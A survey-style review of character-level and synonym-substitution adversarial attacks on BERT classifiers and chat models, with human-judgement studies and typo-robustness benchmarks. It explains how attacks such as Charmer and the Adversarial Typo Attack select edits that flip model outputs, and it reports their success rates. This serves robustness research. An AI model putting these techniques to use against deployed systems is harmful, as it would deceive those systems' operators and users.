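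### What the successful edits look like

The paper lists the edits that each attack made to the first three texts in each dataset that BERT had classified correctly. In several of these texts, ranking words and ranking places led to edits in the same word. In "Everyone really likes the newest benefits", DeepWordBug changed "likes" to "yikes", Charmer changed it to "Yikes", and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues changed it to "lies". In another sentence, DeepWordBug changed "part" to "art" in the phrase "for the most part", and Charmer put a 4 in the same word.

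In other texts, Charmer succeeded by editing words that the ranking attacks left alone. In one film review, the reviewer hopes that a director called Nolan will have a major career. DeepWordBug turned BERT's answer from positive to negative by misspelling three words, "us", "poised" and "inventive". Charmer needed to change only one character in a name that DeepWordBug had not edited, turning "nolan" into "no$an". BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from letters, so the model received "no", "$" and "an". The word "no" may have caused the switch, although the researchers do not discuss it.

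Charmer changed BERT's label for an AP news item about peptides from science and technology to world news by inserting a stray letter in "Study" and changing one "AP" to "AFP", the name of another news agency. DeepWordBug misspelled at least 16 words to change the label of the same item. On another text, "Fears for T N pension after talks", Charmer succeeded by changing "N" to "E" and "after" to ":fter", while DeepWordBug made four edits elsewhere and failed.

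Charmer also changed "not" to "Got" in a sentence saying that some articles on a website "are not able to be searched". Deleting "not" would reverse the meaning of the sentence, so an importance score might well place it near the top. But "not" is a three-letter stop word, so TextFooler and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues both exclude it regardless of its score. These exclusions, rather than the ranking itself, may therefore explain why ranking attacks miss some harmful edits.

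Fifteen texts are too few to show how often any of this happens, but a separate experiment suggests that outright reversals of meaning are uncommon. If an edit reverses a sentence's meaning, any competent model should change its answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested edits made for one model on another, and the highest success rate was 55.48%, for Charmer's edits on MNLI. On AG-News, no combination of attack and models got above 9.77%, so most of the edits seem to exploit the quirks of one model.

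### Ranked, random and exhaustive search

A better test of ranking keeps everything else the same. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran one while deciding how many places Charmer should keep. They allowed one edit per film review and compared three ways of choosing where to make it: Charmer's ranking, a random selection of places, and a search of every place. They tried the same characters at each place and repeated the test with between 1 and 70 places.

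Choosing places by rank worked better than choosing them at random, however many places were tried, and added about a quarter of a second of computing time per text. Trying more places kept raising the success rate, but only slowly after 20, which is under a tenth of the places in an average review. With 20 places and one edit, Charmer fooled BERT on 64.02% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

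So ranking can work well for character edits, at least when the score comes from a trial edit at each place. This is probably because most harmful characters break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, as the space does. Trying a space would then predict fairly well what a "$" or a "4" would do. It would be a poorer guide to the effect of a letter that completes another word, because only one or two letters will do that at any given place. The test cannot show whether Charmer misses such edits, since a review counts as a success if any of the shortlisted edits works.

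This experiment ranks places, but the argument is about ranking words. The closest test of word ranking is in the same paper's appendix, and it examines the extra step for large language models, which masks tokens to find the important ones. For Llama 2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring tokens and tested only 40 places inside them. They then ran the attack without this step.

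| Dataset | Success with important tokens chosen first | Success with every place tested |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.47% | 95.60% |
| QNLI | 93.51% | 96.82% |
| RTE | 97.10% | 98.07% |

Choosing tokens first hardly weakened the attack on film reviews and cut the time per attack from 3.32 seconds to 1.47. But on QNLI it roughly doubled the share of texts that withstood the attack, from 3.2% to 6.5%. The average number of edits hardly changed on any dataset. These results are the best evidence in the attack literature that masking scores lose little, and they count against a strong version of the argument.

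However, the conditions of these experiments limited the harm a poor ranking could do. Ten tokens make up a large part of a short sentence, so even a poor ranking would keep many useful places to edit. The attack could also make up to ten edits, so it could often succeed without the single worst one. Missing a particular edit matters little to an attacker who needs only one error per text, but it might matter much more to someone who wants to know the worst that a single slip could do.

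A direct test would be to try every one-character edit on each text, find the most damaging one, and look up the importance rank of the word it falls in. If that word usually ranks near the top, deletion scores are a good guide, and if it often ranks near the bottom, the argument is right. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried all the necessary edits in their exhaustive search on film reviews, but used the results only to calculate a success rate.

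### The Adversarial Typo Attack

The attacks so far mostly target classifiers. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, attacked chat models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models don't output a single label that an attack could change, so they designed their Adversarial Typo Attack to make the model more likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."

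The loss is low when that reply is likely. Each round begins by ranking the words of the question by the size of the loss gradient. The attack then builds a batch of edited questions. For each one, it picks a random word from the top of the ranking and a random letter in that word, then applies one of four typos: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It keeps the edited question with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there. To measure the damage, the researchers check whether the model's actual answers are correct.

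On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems in words, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell as follows:

| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

Three other small models also lost accuracy on GSM8K. With eight edits, Llama 2-7B fell from 27.3% to 10.6% and Gemma-7B from 39.9% to 23.1%. Losses on two broader test sets, BBH and MMLU, were smaller but clear. In one example, a question contained "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has", and the model confused the number of novels someone wrote this year with the number from last year, although neither typo is a common word or would suggest that mistake to a reader.

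Gan and colleagues compared their attack with random typos. Four random edits lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 39.2%, while four edits chosen by the attack lowered it to 27.1%. Even one chosen edit lowered accuracy slightly more than four random ones. For Gemma-7B, random typos made almost no difference (39.9% before and 40.3% after), while the attack cut accuracy to 29.8%.

Ranking words by gradient may not explain all of this difference, because the attack also builds a batch of edited questions and keeps the best, whereas the random baseline makes its edits without testing them. The batch selection might account for most of the difference or very little. Testing this would require picking words at random and then selecting the best candidate from an equally large batch. Charmer's comparison of ranked and random places is more informative because it tries all the characters in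 both cases.

Of the words that the attack edited, 48.9% were nouns, 16.7% verbs and 14.9% adjectives. Gan and colleagues say that edits to stop words are less frequent and have less effect on overall meaning. This finding seems to contradict the argument more directly, but the attack samples only from words with large gradients, so it may hardly ever have tried a stop word. The low count therefore reflects how the attack ranks words more than how much damage editing stop words could do.

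To show which words the attack edited most, the researchers multiply each word's count by its inverse document frequency (IDF), log(N/d), where N is the number of questions and d is the number that contain the word. This gives common words less weight, and a word that occurs in every question gets a weight of zero. Even so, "which", "an" and "all" are among the most prominent words for MMLU.

The attack is also badly suited to finding look-alike words. It cannot turn "now" into "not", because w and t are not neighbours on the keyboard. Even if it could, the new question would be as easy to answer as the old one, so the edit might not make the model more likely to say it cannot answer. The attack scores edits higher when they make the question harder to process than when they give it a different clear meaning.

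Gan and colleagues collected the edited questions into a benchmark called R²ATA, so that others can test models without needing access to their gradients. Edits made for Mistral-7B also reduced the accuracy of larger models. With four edits, the accuracy of Mixtral, a bigger model from the same company, fell from 68.5% to 57.9% on GSM8K. On samples of 100 questions, eight edits lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 72% to 58%, but GPT-4's only from 88% to 81%.

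GPT-4 was more robust to these particular edits, and the researchers conclude that typos hardly matter to a model that understands text as well as people do. But the attack selected the edits to mislead a much smaller model, and edits selected for GPT-4 itself might have done more harm. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

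### Misspelled words in search queries

Research on search gives stronger support for importance ranking. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) studied a system in which one BERT model turns a question into a vector and another does the same for each passage in a collection. The system returns the passages whose vectors best match the question's.

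In one experiment, researchers added typos to questions from Bing's search logs and checked whether the right passage was still among the top 50 results.

| Where the typos are | Right passage in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| No typos | 73.5% |
| Any word | 46.5% |
| Only words that are not stop words | 39.0% |
| Only phrases that the question shares with the right passage | 34.2% |

The shared phrases are mostly names. In "Where was president Lincoln born?", a typo in "Lincoln" usually does more harm than one in "was".

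The researchers then tried deleting the misspelled words before searching. They measured each word's importance as its IDF divided by the total IDF of the question's words, which makes rare words important. When the misspelled words had low importance, deleting them worked nearly as well as a system they had trained to handle typos. When the words were important, deleting them worked worse than leaving the typos in. A misspelled word can still be useful because it may keep some of the original word's tokens. For example, "robustnessd" becomes "robust", "ness" and "d", which include both tokens of "robustness".

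These results fit the earlier analysis of non-word errors. If a misspelling acts much like a deletion, a typo in a word the system doesn't need should be nearly harmless. For ordinary typos in search queries, it makes sense to fix the important words first.

The search experiments are much weaker evidence about look-alikes. Most of the typos produced non-words, and the deletion remedy requires the system to identify which words are wrong, which is much harder with real-word errors. A look-alike also matters less in search, because a passage about a drug's approval is relevant to a query about the drug with either word. IDF measures how rare a word is, not how much a model relies on it. Rare words also appeared less often in the system's training data, and Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that typos in such words did more harm, so their results cannot separate the effect of a word's importance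 from that of its unfamiliarity.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Some newer attacks still rank words by importance but get the scores from a new source. Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, target classifiers that come with an explanation tool, which highlights the words behind each decision. Their attack, AdvChar, takes importance scores from the highlighting, so it needs neither gradients nor the model's confidence. It then replaces characters in the top words with similar-looking ones, aiming to change the classifier's answer while leaving the explanation much the same. AdvChar reached success rates of up to 79% on film reviews and news, and 80% on questions from Yahoo Answers, changing about two characters per text on average.

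*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) describes another attack that ranks words with an explanation method. The method, SHAP, scores each word by its average contribution across many combinations of present and absent words. This score takes more of the context into account than a single deletion does, but like the deletion score, it covers only words already in the text.

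Other methods give up word ranking and use gradients to compare the edits themselves. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) does this to find difficult examples for training. It considers all the one-character variants of a sentence x and chooses the variant z with the largest value of

g · (E(z) − E(x))

where E turns a text into its token vectors and g is the gradient of the loss at the original sentence. The product estimates how much each variant would raise the loss, as HotFlip's formula does for single letters. "Not" competes with every other edit on equal terms, however unimportant "now" may be.

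This estimate is most reliable for small moves, but *Small Data, Big Noise* itself shows that many character edits land far from the original sentence, while most word-level edits stay close to it. Training on the result can also teach the model to ignore a real change of meaning, for example if the chosen variant contains "not approved" but keeps the label for "now approved".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues had already found that gradients can be a poor substitute for trying the edits. In one version of Charmer, they still shortlisted positions to edit, but used gradients to choose the character instead of running the model on every candidate. They blended the candidates' vectors in adjustable proportions, used gradients to find the most harmful blend, and took the edit with the largest share. This was faster on all five datasets, but against BERT the attack's success rate fell from 97.68%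 to 81.19% on QNLI and from 97.01% to 72.64% on RTE. On film reviews it fell only from 100% to 97.52%.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCR-Attack*, report better results with a related idea. Their attack uses two tables of adjustable numbers, one for where to insert characters and one for which characters to insert. It improves both tables together using gradients, then converts them into a set of insertions that it makes all at once. On three open language models, its success rate was up to 21.45 percentage points higher than that of other recent attacks, and it ran up to 3.66 times as fast. It only inserts characters, so it can turn "now" into "know" or "snow", but not into "not". Like Charmer, it differs from the attacks it was compared with in more than the ranking step, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from dropping word scores.

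## Human judgements of which edits keep the meaning

Researchers often describe synonym swaps as "meaning-preserving" and misspellings as noise. Several teams have tested whether synonym swaps do preserve meaning by showing edited texts to people. The results depend heavily on whether the raters were asked to judge similarity, meaning or the correct answer.

### Asking raters about synonym swaps

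When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they asked judges to compare 100 edited film reviews and 100 edited sentence pairs with the originals. The judges scored each comparison 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" or 0 for "dissimilar". The averages were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs, which suggests that the word swaps changed the meaning little.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking raters to judge similarity. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if one word reverses the meaning, as in "The bridge is now open" and "The bridge is not open". They instead asked raters how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They took 100 successful attacks for each combination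 of attack method and dataset, highlighted the changed characters, and collected ten answers per text from paid online workers.

TextFooler averaged 3.28, and another synonym attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Both scored below 4 ("agree"), the pass mark Morris and colleagues proposed. The raters often disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

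TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a film review, and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. "Hardly" and "just" are close in meaning in "she had hardly arrived", but here the swap turns a complaint into faint praise, so the new answer is defensible. Another edit changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", which is nonsense but leaves the reviewer's opinion of the film mostly unchanged.

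Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked raters to judge one word swap at a time. Raters saw 100 word pairs from each of four attacks without any context, and another 100 inside a short stretch of text. They rated how much they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

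| Attack | Where it finds replacements | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | nearby word vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary database | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | words BERT predicts for the position | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | words BERT predicts for the position | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's rating fell by more than a point when raters saw the context, probably because many of its replacements are synonyms of the original word in some other sense. The two attacks that use BERT's predictions did worst. BERT predicts words that fit the sentence, even if they change its meaning, so it could replace "open" with "closed" in "The bridge is now open."

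Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks preserve the meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ sum of p(i) × qⁱ over all i

TextFooler's q is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has only a 1.4% chance. The estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, hence the claim that 96% to 99% of these attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

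That figure is probably too pessimistic. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, but some texts may be easy to reword and others hard. In the extreme case, if 24% of texts received only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words each changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is instead too optimistic, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. The ratings of single swaps are better evidence because they don't depend on either assumption.

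### Whether the correct answer survives

A swap can change what a text means to a reader without changing its label, as "smithereens" does. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured both kinds of change. Their 378 participants read short reviews, some edited by one of nine word-based attacks, and labelled each as positive or negative. They chose the correct label for 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the edited ones.

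Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the edited texts in the wrong class. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points. Results varied widely by attack. Participants chose the correct label 55.4% of the time with BAE and another attack, CLARE, which is little better than chance. With TextFooler they were correct 85.9% of the time, not significantly worse than with the originals.

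Participants also saw some edited texts beside the originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The average rating was 2.11 overall and 2.47 for TextFooler. TextFooler's edits therefore usually preserve the sentiment while changing what the review says. Texts with more altered words scored lower for meaning, but participants were no more likely to mislabel them.

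Judgements of sentiment may be unusually robust to word changes, because a review often contains several words that express the same opinion. But the answer to a question about whether a committee has approved a drug can depend on a single word.

Synonym swaps were noticeable too. Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.33% of the edited texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks because people easily notice typos and spelling checkers can often reverse them. This suggests that typos look suspicious, but it doesn't show that they change the meaning.

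The difference between meaning and label also matters for a statistic that Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite in arguing for character-level attacks. They write that 56.5% of the edits by TextGrad, a gradient-based synonym attack, change the meaning of the sentence. The figure comes from a small experiment in *TextGrad* (2022), in which four annotators labelled the sentiment of edited film-review sentences without being told the original label. The sentences were ones that both TextGrad and a version of BAE had successfully attacked, with 100 edited by each. On average, the annotators' labels matched the original for 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's, so the 56.5% is the share of TextGrad's sentences whose labels didn't match.

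The remaining 56.5% is the share of sentences whose sentiment label changed. The share whose meaning changed could be higher, because a swap like "smithereens" can change the meaning without changing the label. It could be lower, because annotators sometimes mislabel unedited sentences and the experiment did not measure how often. With two possible labels, guessing would match the original half the time. The annotators matched it less often, which hints that some edits reversed the sentiment, but with only 100 sentences per attack the difference could be chance.

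### Why the filters let bad swaps through

Synonym attacks have automatic filters meant to reject replacements with the wrong meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined both the replacements and the filters, using WordNet instead of human raters. WordNet lists a word's synonyms separately for each of its senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a suitable replacement. "Urge" doesn't fit here because it is a synonym only when "recommend" means to push for something.

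PWWS does not make this distinction. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements in news items that PWWS had edited. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the original word as used in the sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of it. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical.

Some of the 75.4% may be acceptable to a reader, because a program decided which sense each word had in context, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also divides some words into senses so similar that a synonym for one fits another. But the low ratings for PWWS in Hauser and colleagues' experiment suggest that many of these replacements are wrong.

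TextFooler and the BERT-based attacks take replacements from a longer list of candidates. Chiang and Lee sorted the top 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed. These are the average numbers of each type:

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
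| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

WordNet's synonym lists are short, so some of the candidates in the last column may be good replacements, but the filters still have to remove many others.

The first filter uses counter-fitted word vectors, which keep antonyms apart, and rejects a replacement if its vector is too far from the original word's. Chiang and Lee measured how well closeness separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Counter-fitted vectors scored 0.980 against antonyms. They scored only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms, because a word has one vector for all its senses. They scored 0.433, worse than chance, against other forms of the same word, because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any synonym is.

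The second filter compares whole sentences or stretches of text. A sentence encoder turns the original and the edited version into one vector each, and the attack rejects the edit if the two vectors are not similar enough. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items and found that antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Changing "approved" to "rejected" would probably pass this filter as easily as changing it to "endorsed", because the encoder responds mainly to the many words that stay the same.

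Morris and colleagues made TextFooler's edits keep the meaning better by raising both similarity thresholds and adding a grammar checker. The average meaning score for single-sentence film reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5. But across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, so much of TextFooler's apparent success depended on swaps that people would not accept.

In one case, the stricter attack changed BERT's answer by turning "film" into "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Chiang and Lee point out that the attack often substitutes another form of the same word, since these forms have the most similar vectors. The grammar checker doesn't prevent this. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each news item, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. "Film" and "films" differ by one letter, so a synonym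 attack with strict meaning limits can make the same edit as a character-level attack.

### Reading misspelled and scrambled text

People can read badly damaged text. In an experiment by Eger and colleagues, six volunteers tried to restore sentences full of look-alike characters. They got 75% of the sentences exactly right when the only change was an added accent or similar mark, compared with 72.5% when the sentences were untouched, so the accents did no measurable harm. The errors on untouched sentences were small copying mistakes, such as typing the wrong kind of quotation mark.

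The volunteers made more errors when a program chose the substitutes purely by shape. The program sometimes picked a different letter, such as "b" for "h", and it also replaced digits. Numbers were especially hard to restore, because readers can work out most damaged words from the rest of the sentence but can rarely tell whether a damaged digit was a 3 or an 8.

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, collected ways of damaging text that people should still be able to read. Shuffling the inner letters turns "Adversarial attacks are harmless" into "Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels", and removing the vowels turns it into "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss". Their rules protect some short words, for example by leaving the vowels in words of up to three letters. They relied on earlier research and ran no reading experiment.

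For shuffled letters, Eger and Benz cite a 2006 paper by the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues as evidence that people still understand words whose first and last letters stay in place. Its title, "Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres: There is a cost", shows both the ability and its limit. Eger and Benz also include a version that shuffles every letter, which they don't expect people to read well.

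Keeping the first and last letters makes a damaged word easier to recognise, but it doesn't always preserve the meaning. Swapping two inner letters turns "form" into "from", "trial" into "trail" and "united" into "untied". Each result is a correctly spelled word, so readers will take it as the intended one if the context doesn't reveal the slip.

Misspellings change the meaning of short words most easily. Deleting a letter from "she" gives "he", "se" or "sh". Most readers of "Se signed the lease" will guess "she", though they might wonder whether it was "he". "He signed the lease" reads normally but describes a different person. Deleting a letter from a long word such as "development" does much less damage, because none of the results is another English word.

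Formento and colleagues adapted a standard test of reading efficiency to measure how fast two reviewers could read lists of altered words aloud. The reviewers read words with a single type of punctuation mark inserted about nine times as fast as words with extra letters. A hyphen or an apostrophe is easy to ignore, while an extra letter could belong to the word. We can infer little about everyday typos from this result because the test involved only two readers, used words without a sentence around them, and could insert several characters into one word.

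### Using a language model as the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model instead. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that applies 68 kinds of edit to a text. To check whether the edits preserve meaning, Tran used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts. The model classified 74% of the word-level edits as keeping the meaning. The average was 67% for all edits meant to keep the meaning and 15% for those meant to change the content.

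The 74% covers fifteen kinds of edit, including typos, synonyms and confusable words such as "their" for "there", but also British spellings and extra spaces. Tran gives no separate rates for typos, synonyms and confusable words, so we can't tell which of them best preserves the meaning. All 313 pairs come from six original texts. The 15% shows that the judge can detect large changes, such as added instructions, but it doesn't show whether the judge would notice "now" changed to "not".

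The judge, Llama, gave low scores to edits that replace characters, including look-alike letters, unusual capitals and missing vowels. Tran says these edits change how the text looks, but a reader still recovers the same meaning. If so, the low scores reflect how the judge processes text more than any change in meaning. Llama receives the altered words as unfamiliar tokens, much as the models under test do, so its scores partly measure how well a model can read the edited text rather than whether a person would find the same meaning in it.

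The judge can also be too lenient. It approved a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems to be a different question. In another set of examples, the judge treated "Which off the following" as equivalent to "Which of the following". Most readers would agree, although the typo made a model change its answer.

### The order for people and the order for models

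None of these experiments asked the same people the same question about synonym swaps and misspellings. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a suitable method in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* to validate typos at three levels of severity. Two raters compared each misspelled prompt with the original and judged separately whether it kept the overall meaning and whether it kept the information needed for the task. A third rater settled disagreements. The separate question about information matters because a typo in a number can leave the gist of a problem intact while making it impossible to solve. Applying the same procedure to synonym swaps would allow a direct comparison.

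The ratings of synonym attacks also make synonym swaps look worse at keeping the meaning than they are in ordinary rewording. The ratings do show that the swaps chosen by attacks often change the meaning, but raters mostly saw edits that had already fooled a classifier, and changing the meaning is one reliable way to do that. A swap such as "currently" for "now" in the bridge sentence would rarely appear in such a sample.

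Edits that change a text more for people often seem to change it less for models. A reader recovers "explains" from "expkains" almost at once but takes "just memorable" to mean something different from "hardly memorable". For a model, the misspelling is often the bigger change because the tokenizer splits it into unfamiliar pieces. Real-word errors such as "not" for "now" are an exception because they can mislead readers too.

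Sentence encoders, like language models, can treat typos as larger changes than synonym swaps. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on news items, DeepWordBug's typos had an average similarity of 0.78 to the original text, compared with 0.84 for TextFooler's swaps, even though TextFooler changed more than four times as many characters. Part of this difference arises because TextFooler rejects low-similarity edits as it runs. Formento and colleagues discard any edit that scores below 0.8, a threshold that would exclude a text with DeepWordBug's average score and accept one with TextFooler's. Such a filter can remove typos that people read easily and keep synonym swaps that people would reject.

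## Benchmark tests of misspellings and synonyms

Unlike attacks, the tests in this section edit the text at random or by a fixed rule, without looking at the model's output. They measure how much ordinary typos and rewordings lower accuracy on average over hundreds or thousands of questions, so a rare slip such as "not" for "now" will hardly affect the result.

### Misspellings and rewording on the same questions

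In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) misspelled and reworded the same questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, maths and logic. They tested two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

For the misspellings, a program gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. For the rewordings, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, paraphrased each question. The paraphrases closest to synonym swaps are the "lexical" ones, which change the choice of words. These are the average accuracies when the prompt contained no worked examples:

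| Model | Clean | With typos | Reworded | Loss from typos | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 74.36% | 78.56% | 4.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 64.65% | 69.14% | 9.32 | 4.83 |
| Qwen 32B | 81.53% | 73.99% | 81.08% | 7.54 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 8B | 78.50% | 70.00% | 78.30% | 8.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 4B | 75.71% | 66.44% | 75.15% | 9.27 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 58.92% | 65.58% | 7.49 | 0.83 |
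| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 57.59% | 66.59% | 7.08 | −1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 34.16% | 46.21% | 9.32 | −2.73 |

Typos lowered every model's score more than rewording did. Scores fell by an average of 7.9 percentage points with typos and 0.3 with rewording, and two Llama models did better on the reworded questions. GPT-5 was the only model that lost much from rewording. However, it scored lower on the original questions than Qwen 4B, a far smaller model, probably because the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When they added worked examples to the prompts for the open models, typos still lowered scores more in every case, though the gap narrowed for Llama 3.1 70B, which lost 5.85 points with typos and 3.76 with rewording.

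This is good evidence that heavy misspelling lowers accuracy more than careful rewording, but the two edits are not equally severe. The typos affect about half the words in a question. The paraphrases may even make some questions easier, because GPT-4o tends to replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, a possibility Romanou and colleagues raise. They also varied the number of typos for two of the open models and found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. One typo per question would therefore probably lower accuracy much less than the heavy misspelling did.

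A fair comparison would change the same number of words in both versions. Setting both edits to the same rate doesn't ensure this, because one rate may apply to characters and the other to tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies several kinds of edit, including synonym swaps, to the same 300 passages. One condition replaces each character with probability p, and another replaces each token with probability p. If p is 10%, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing a wrong character, while a word that is a single token has a 10% chance of being replaced.

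Splitting words does not always do much harm. In another condition, Romanou and colleagues gave each word a 30% chance of being split by a space, and Qwen 32B lost only 0.5 points, compared with 7.5 from typos. The lower rate explains some of this difference, but a split word also keeps all its letters in order. Claude, however, lost more from random runs of spaces (6.5 points) than from typos, so misspellings are not always the most harmful change to a text's surface.

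Lighter edits produce smaller losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French questions. For all six, keyboard typos at the highest setting lowered accuracy more than the other edits compared, but only by 0.89 to 4.02 points.

### Errors that don't come from misreading

Romanou and colleagues checked whether edits had changed the answers to questions, since a question may no longer have the same answer if half its words contain typos. They tested the four kinds of edit most likely to cause trouble, which were typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. They asked GPT-5, this time with more reasoning, whether each edit had changed or removed anything needed to reach the original answer. It found a problem in only five of 2,400 edited questions, involving words that relate quantities, such as "greater than", as well as mathematical notation and scientific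 constants.

Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. GPT-5 almost never reported a problem, so most of the disagreements must be cases where the experts saw a problem and GPT-5 reported none. The true share of damaged questions may therefore be nearer 6% than the reported 0.2%. Damage on that scale could explain a good part of Claude's 4.3-point loss from typos, but a smaller share of the larger losses.

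Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, reduce this risk by leaving numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words. Liu and colleagues, who use the same typo program, still treat its 70% setting as a stress test, because typos at that level may leave readers unable to recover information the task requires.

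A model can also interpret a misspelled question correctly and still fail the test. Romanou and colleagues ran two of the open models on HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model completes short computer programs. Edits to words and spacing cut Qwen 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their code, for example by writing "numbe r" for a variable called "number", so the programs failed even when their logic was sound. The same group of edits caused smaller drops on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with numerical answers, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 50.2% and Llama's from 53.8% to 50.5%.

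### Why an older benchmark seems to disagree

*PromptRobust* (2023), also known as PromptBench, is usually remembered for the opposite result, that replacing words did more damage than adding typos. But it compared the most harmful replacements that attack programs could find, not ordinary synonyms. Human ratings of TextFooler and similar attacks showed that synonyms chosen this way often change the meaning.

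The edits also fell on different parts of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues edited the questions themselves, and they list PromptBench as editing only the instructions. A bad synonym in an instruction such as "Classify the review as positive or negative" can spoil the answer for every review that follows. *PromptRobust* also tested models from 2023 or earlier, on samples of each dataset to save computation. The results of *PromptRobust* and Brittlebench can both be right, because a search may find very harmful synonyms even if most are harmless.

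### Typos in other languages

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates human typos in twelve languages. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys on each language's own keyboard, swaps adjacent letters only if different hands type them, and is more likely to put typos in long words and in the later letters of a word. The number of typos is 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words. They tested eighteen open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma family, the Qwen family and the OLMo family, which was trained mostly on English. The tasks included reading comprehension, general knowledge, maths and translation.

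The table gives average scores on clean text and with typos at the 10% rate, for five of the languages.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 | 62.3 → 58.8 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| German | 53.0 → 52.2 | 52.9 → 50.8 | 40.9 → 38.3 |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 52.4 | 41.9 → 35.3 |
| Arabic | 51.3 → 46.3 | 47.2 → 44.6 | 30.6 → 28.5 |
| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 | 38.3 → 31.6 | 20.3 → 19.1 |

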